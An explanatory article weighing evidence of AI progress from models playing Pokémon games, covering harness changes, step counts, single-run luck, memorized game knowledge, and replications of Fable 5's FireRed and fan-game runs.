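### Changes to the harness

Hershey changed the harness for most models, and nobody is known to have rerun an old model on a newer version. This is a problem because the biggest changes came just before the biggest advances. Opus 4.5, the first Claude to get through the Team Rocket Hideout, was also the first with a navigator that avoided spinner tiles. Opus 4.7, the first to get out of Victory Road, was also the first with a zoom tool and longer button sequences. Opus 4.1 might have got through the hideout with the newer navigator.

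However, Hershey also removed some of the help, including the critic and much of the advice in the prompt. Some of the advances didn't depend on the new tools. The navigator changes didn't point out the tree outside Erika's gym, which Opus 4.5 found anyway, and Opus 4.7 recognized the switches in Victory Road without zooming in. The fairest comparison is between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, because there are no known additions to the harness between them. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about a seventh of the steps Opus 4.5 took.

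A controlled comparison exists for Google's Gemini models. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares runs of Pokémon Crystal by Gemini 2.5 Pro and the newer Gemini 3 Pro on the same harness. Gemini 3 Pro reached comparable early milestones in roughly half the turns and used about 60% fewer tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The biggest difference came at a lighthouse with pits in its floors. Gemini 3 Pro at first avoided the pits as dangerous, but after running out of safer options it stepped into one, which was the way through. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept acting on wrong assumptions and took 16,403 turns to get the badge that follows. This resembles the difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, and here the harness can't explain it.

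The paper also gives a reason to doubt that old Claude models would have done better on the newer harness. In another experiment, the researchers let Gemini models rewrite their own prompts, tools and notes while playing Pokémon Emerald. With this ability, the strongest model, Gemini 3 Pro, went from 98% of the milestones for $215 to 100% for $130. The weakest, Flash-Lite, reached 20% with the minimal harness and at most 13% when it could rewrite its prompts, tools and notes. Extra freedom helps only a model that can use it well, and Opus 4 already got into trouble by queuing too many button presses, so the longer sequences that Opus 4.7 was allowed might have made Opus 4 play worse.

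### What a richer harness can do

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, which is nearly identical to Red, in May 2025, a year before Claude finished Red. Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, ran it on a stream inspired by Claude's. The first win took more than 800 hours, and Zhang kept adjusting the harness during the run, as *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* points out. A second run, with a newer version of the model and a more developed harness, took 406 hours.

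| Model | Game | Harness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Blue | Elaborate | Finished in 406 hours |
| o3 | Red | Elaborate | Finished in 388 hours |
| GPT-5.1 | Crystal | Fairly simple, but with a map | Finished in 108 hours |
| Claude Opus 4 | Red | Simple | Three badges after 380 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | Simple, with zoom and stored screenshots | Finished in about 325 hours |

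Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Opus 4 all came out in spring 2025. Gemini had better vision than Claude, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Zhang's harness included a map and helper agents with their own instructions. One planned routes and another solved boulder puzzles, which later held up Opus 4.6 for months. Zhang described the two harnesses as "very different" on the stream's information page, Gemini Plays Pokemon (2025), and asked viewers not to treat the race as a serious competition.

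Not every aid makes such a difference. *Research Notes*, a post about running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Pokémon Red, describes a tool that let the models attach permanent labels to places on the map. It stopped them from forgetting where the healing centre was, but the post describes the overall benefit as marginal. So it's hard to tell from a list of changes how much a new harness helped.

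Zhang later removed many of the aids. Around March 2026, Gemini finished Blue again without the map, the ready-made helpers for routes and boulders, or the precomputed list of walkable tiles. The harness was roughly comparable to Claude's, although Gemini could still write Python programs to plan its routes. This win is better evidence of improvement than the 2025 one, because a newer Gemini finished without help that the earlier one had relied on.

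None of this evidence shows how Claude ranks against its rivals. In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) argue that no meaningful comparison is possible when the games, harnesses and ways of counting all differ. For example, they ask whether Gemini 3 Pro finishing a game in 173 hours was better than Opus 4.6 reaching Victory Road.

### Counting steps

Step counts for Opus 4.7 aren't comparable with those for Opus 4.6, because the newer model could press more buttons in each step. One viewer suspected that Opus 4.7 would be slower than Opus 4.6 if measured by button presses. Another thought the longer button sequences had helped more in Victory Road than the zoom tool had, because running from wild Pokémon took up less of the context window.

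Karten, Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by counting button presses, so a step that presses A twice and then Down counts as three. Hershey could do the same if the stream's logs are complete. Hours are a rougher measure because they also depend on how quickly Anthropic's servers produce the model's answers.

This weakens claims about how efficient Opus 4.7 was, but it did finish the game. Opus 4.6 spent months in Victory Road without getting out, so it didn't fail for lack of steps.

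### One run per model

Most of the models had a single public run, and luck can greatly affect the result of one run. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play Emerald up to the first gym several times on the same harness. Its times ranged from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes, on a stretch that an average person finishes in under an hour and a half.

Opus 4.5 took seven times as many steps as Opus 4.6. Leaving out Opus 4.5's steps in Silph Co. and the Pokémon Mansion reduces the gap to a little over twofold, which luck could easily explain. Luck is a less convincing explanation for why Opus 4.5 got badly stuck in both buildings.

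Of the seven models that reached Celadon City, the first four stopped there and the last three got past it. If chance had decided which three got past, the probability that it would be the last three is 1 in 35. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the harness also changed between the fourth model and the fifth.

The evidence from Victory Road is weaker, since two models failed there and one succeeded. Opus 4.7 may also have been lucky to play without Dig, and nobody can tell how much that mattered without a second run.

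### What the models already knew

Pokémon Red is one of the most thoroughly documented games on the internet, and every model on the stream had read about it in training. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on how to progress through several Pokémon games. The models answered almost perfectly for Red and Crystal but got less than 30% right for two fan-made games. GPT-5, for instance, knew two things about Red that a child would have to find out by exploring: the guards outside Saffron City let the player through in exchange for a drink, and a vending machine on the roof of Celadon's department store sells one.

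Claude models used this kind of knowledge too. Later ones recalled roughly where dungeon exits and HMs were. On its first run, Gemini knew that the way out of Cerulean City was past a tree on the east side that has to be removed with Cut. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which got stuck in that city, apparently didn't know this. Later Claude models did, so some of their progress may have come from remembering more of the game rather than playing it better.

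Better recall is unlikely to explain most of the progress. The models seemed to recall very little about how to solve individual puzzles, and they lost most of their time on these. Opus 4.5 recalled that Cut had something to do with Erika's gym but still tried to cut through the roof. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues similarly argue that turning knowledge of Pokémon into thousands of good decisions is very different from answering questions about it.

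Ashok and colleagues tested how much knowing the game helps by running the same agent, based on Gemini 3.6 Flash, on Pokémon Red and on the fan-made Pokémon Brown. In Red, it planned from the first screen to trigger a scene with Professor Oak by trying to walk out of town. Within 100 rounds it had its first Pokémon, had won a battle and had visited the next town. Then it got stuck because it forgot that it already had a Pokémon and kept trying to choose another. In Brown, where the player gets the first Pokémon in a neighbouring town to the south, the agent had no such plan and never left the starting town.

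A more serious suspicion is that Anthropic trained Claude on the game. Companies have an incentive to train for tests they know the public will watch, and the stream was well known by 2026. Hershey said in 2025 that Claude hadn't been trained to play. Viewers who doubt the suspicion add that Anthropic would presumably have done it sooner, before Google's and OpenAI's models finished the game. Some observers had expected such training to let Opus 4 finish the game easily, but it won only three badges. Later models improved fairly gradually and still made errors that a model trained on the game should not have made, such as mistaking a door for a conveyor belt.

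This is good evidence against deliberate training up to Opus 4.7, but text about earlier runs, including viewers' accounts of where Claude got stuck, may still have ended up in later models' training data. The suspicion is stronger for Fable 5 because some people who studied Anthropic's short videos of its run thought they saw signs of this, though the videos show too little to settle the question.

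### Fable 5 and FireRed

Fable 5 beat FireRed from screenshots alone, while Anthropic said that earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with extra tools. The main objection to the stream as evidence of improvement, that newer models may have had better tools, therefore doesn't apply to this win.

Fable 5 finished FireRed in just over 50 hours, compared with about 30 for an average person. Opus 4.7 had taken more than twelve times as long as a person on Red. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took about an hour longer than Fable 5 on FireRed, using a much more elaborate harness.

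Anthropic published very little to back this up. It gave no step count or cost, and it didn't release the harness or the full recording. It also didn't say how far the earlier models had got in FireRed, or how many attempts Fable 5 had made. Finishing on the first attempt would be much more impressive than finishing once in twenty attempts.

The blogger Qingze Hu, who writes as qingze, tried to replicate the result in July. Hu's harness gave Fable 5 a screenshot and its own notes at each turn, and a single tool for pressing buttons. The game didn't pause while the model was thinking. Playing a Chinese fan translation of FireRed, Fable 5 won its first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. Hu stopped the run at 2,000 turns, when the model was on its way to Mt. Moon.

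This confirms that Fable 5 can play from screenshots alone. It also counts against Ashok and colleagues' conclusion that even the best models can't play through a game like Pokémon without hand-built aids. They had tested smaller, cheaper models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Hu went further and said that finishing the game depends on budget rather than capability. Winning one badge doesn't show that, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three and Opus 4.6 won all eight before getting stuck.

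Hu also found clear signs that Fable 5 remembered the game. At turn 78, the model wrote in its notes that it would need to collect Oak's Parcel from a shop in the next city, but the game didn't mention the parcel until turn 219. The model also knew in advance which Pokémon its rival would choose. Hu's prompt had told it not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games, but this instruction made little difference.

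As a check, Hu ran the same setup on Crystal, where Fable 5 failed three times to cross an early road. Hu attributed this to less precise recall of Crystal. That may be part of it, but the failure looks more like poor navigation than missing knowledge, because Fable 5 had identified the town it was heading for and couldn't find a way past the ledges.

Hu's next test, *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*, again shows how much a harness can affect a turn count. The same model won its first badge in Sapphire after about 1,110 turns, 38% fewer than in FireRed. Hu had removed the advice to keep button sequences short and had let the model decide what to put in its notes. The model pressed an average of 4.26 buttons per turn, up from 3.34. At those averages, the first badge took about 4,700 presses in Sapphire and 6,000 in FireRed, only about 21% fewer. The games differ, so the comparison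 is rough, but much of the apparent gain in speed came from fitting more presses into each turn.

### A game with no guide to remember

*The Brave Wanderer* describes how Hu then gave Fable 5 a game that was very unlikely to be covered in its training data. It was a Chinese translation of a Spanish fan-made game released in January 2026, and the player joins Team Rocket. After 2,000 turns, which cost $113.44, Fable 5 was in the middle of the first mission, a point a person would reach in 40 to 60 minutes. In FireRed, it had got as far in 2,000 turns as a person does in two and a half to three hours.

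Fable 5 still learned from experience. After losing to another recruit, it wrote a plan for the rematch, trained its Pokémon and won. It updated its notes about as often as in FireRed, but it wrote 905 times that something was "blocked", compared with 264 times in FireRed, and it often went back to people it had already spoken to. At turn 456 it stood in front of a healing centre and walked on. A later quest sent it to that building, and more than 1,500 turns after first seeing the building, it was still guessing at the location.

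Hu estimates that about half of the model's fluency in FireRed came from memorized guides. That figure is too precise for a comparison based on one run of each game, especially since the fan-made game starts in a harder maze. But the result fits what Ashok and colleagues found with Pokémon Brown, and the two findings together suggest that a win in a famous game overstates how well a model would do in an unfamiliar one.

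The runs don't rule out improvement. Hu ran only Fable 5 on the Team Rocket game, so its run can't be compared with an earlier Claude's. Hu plans to test Fable 5 next on a version of FireRed with a rearranged map, where remembering the original map would mislead the model. Running Opus 4.7 on the same map and harness would show how much of Fable 5's advantage remains when neither model can rely on a guide.
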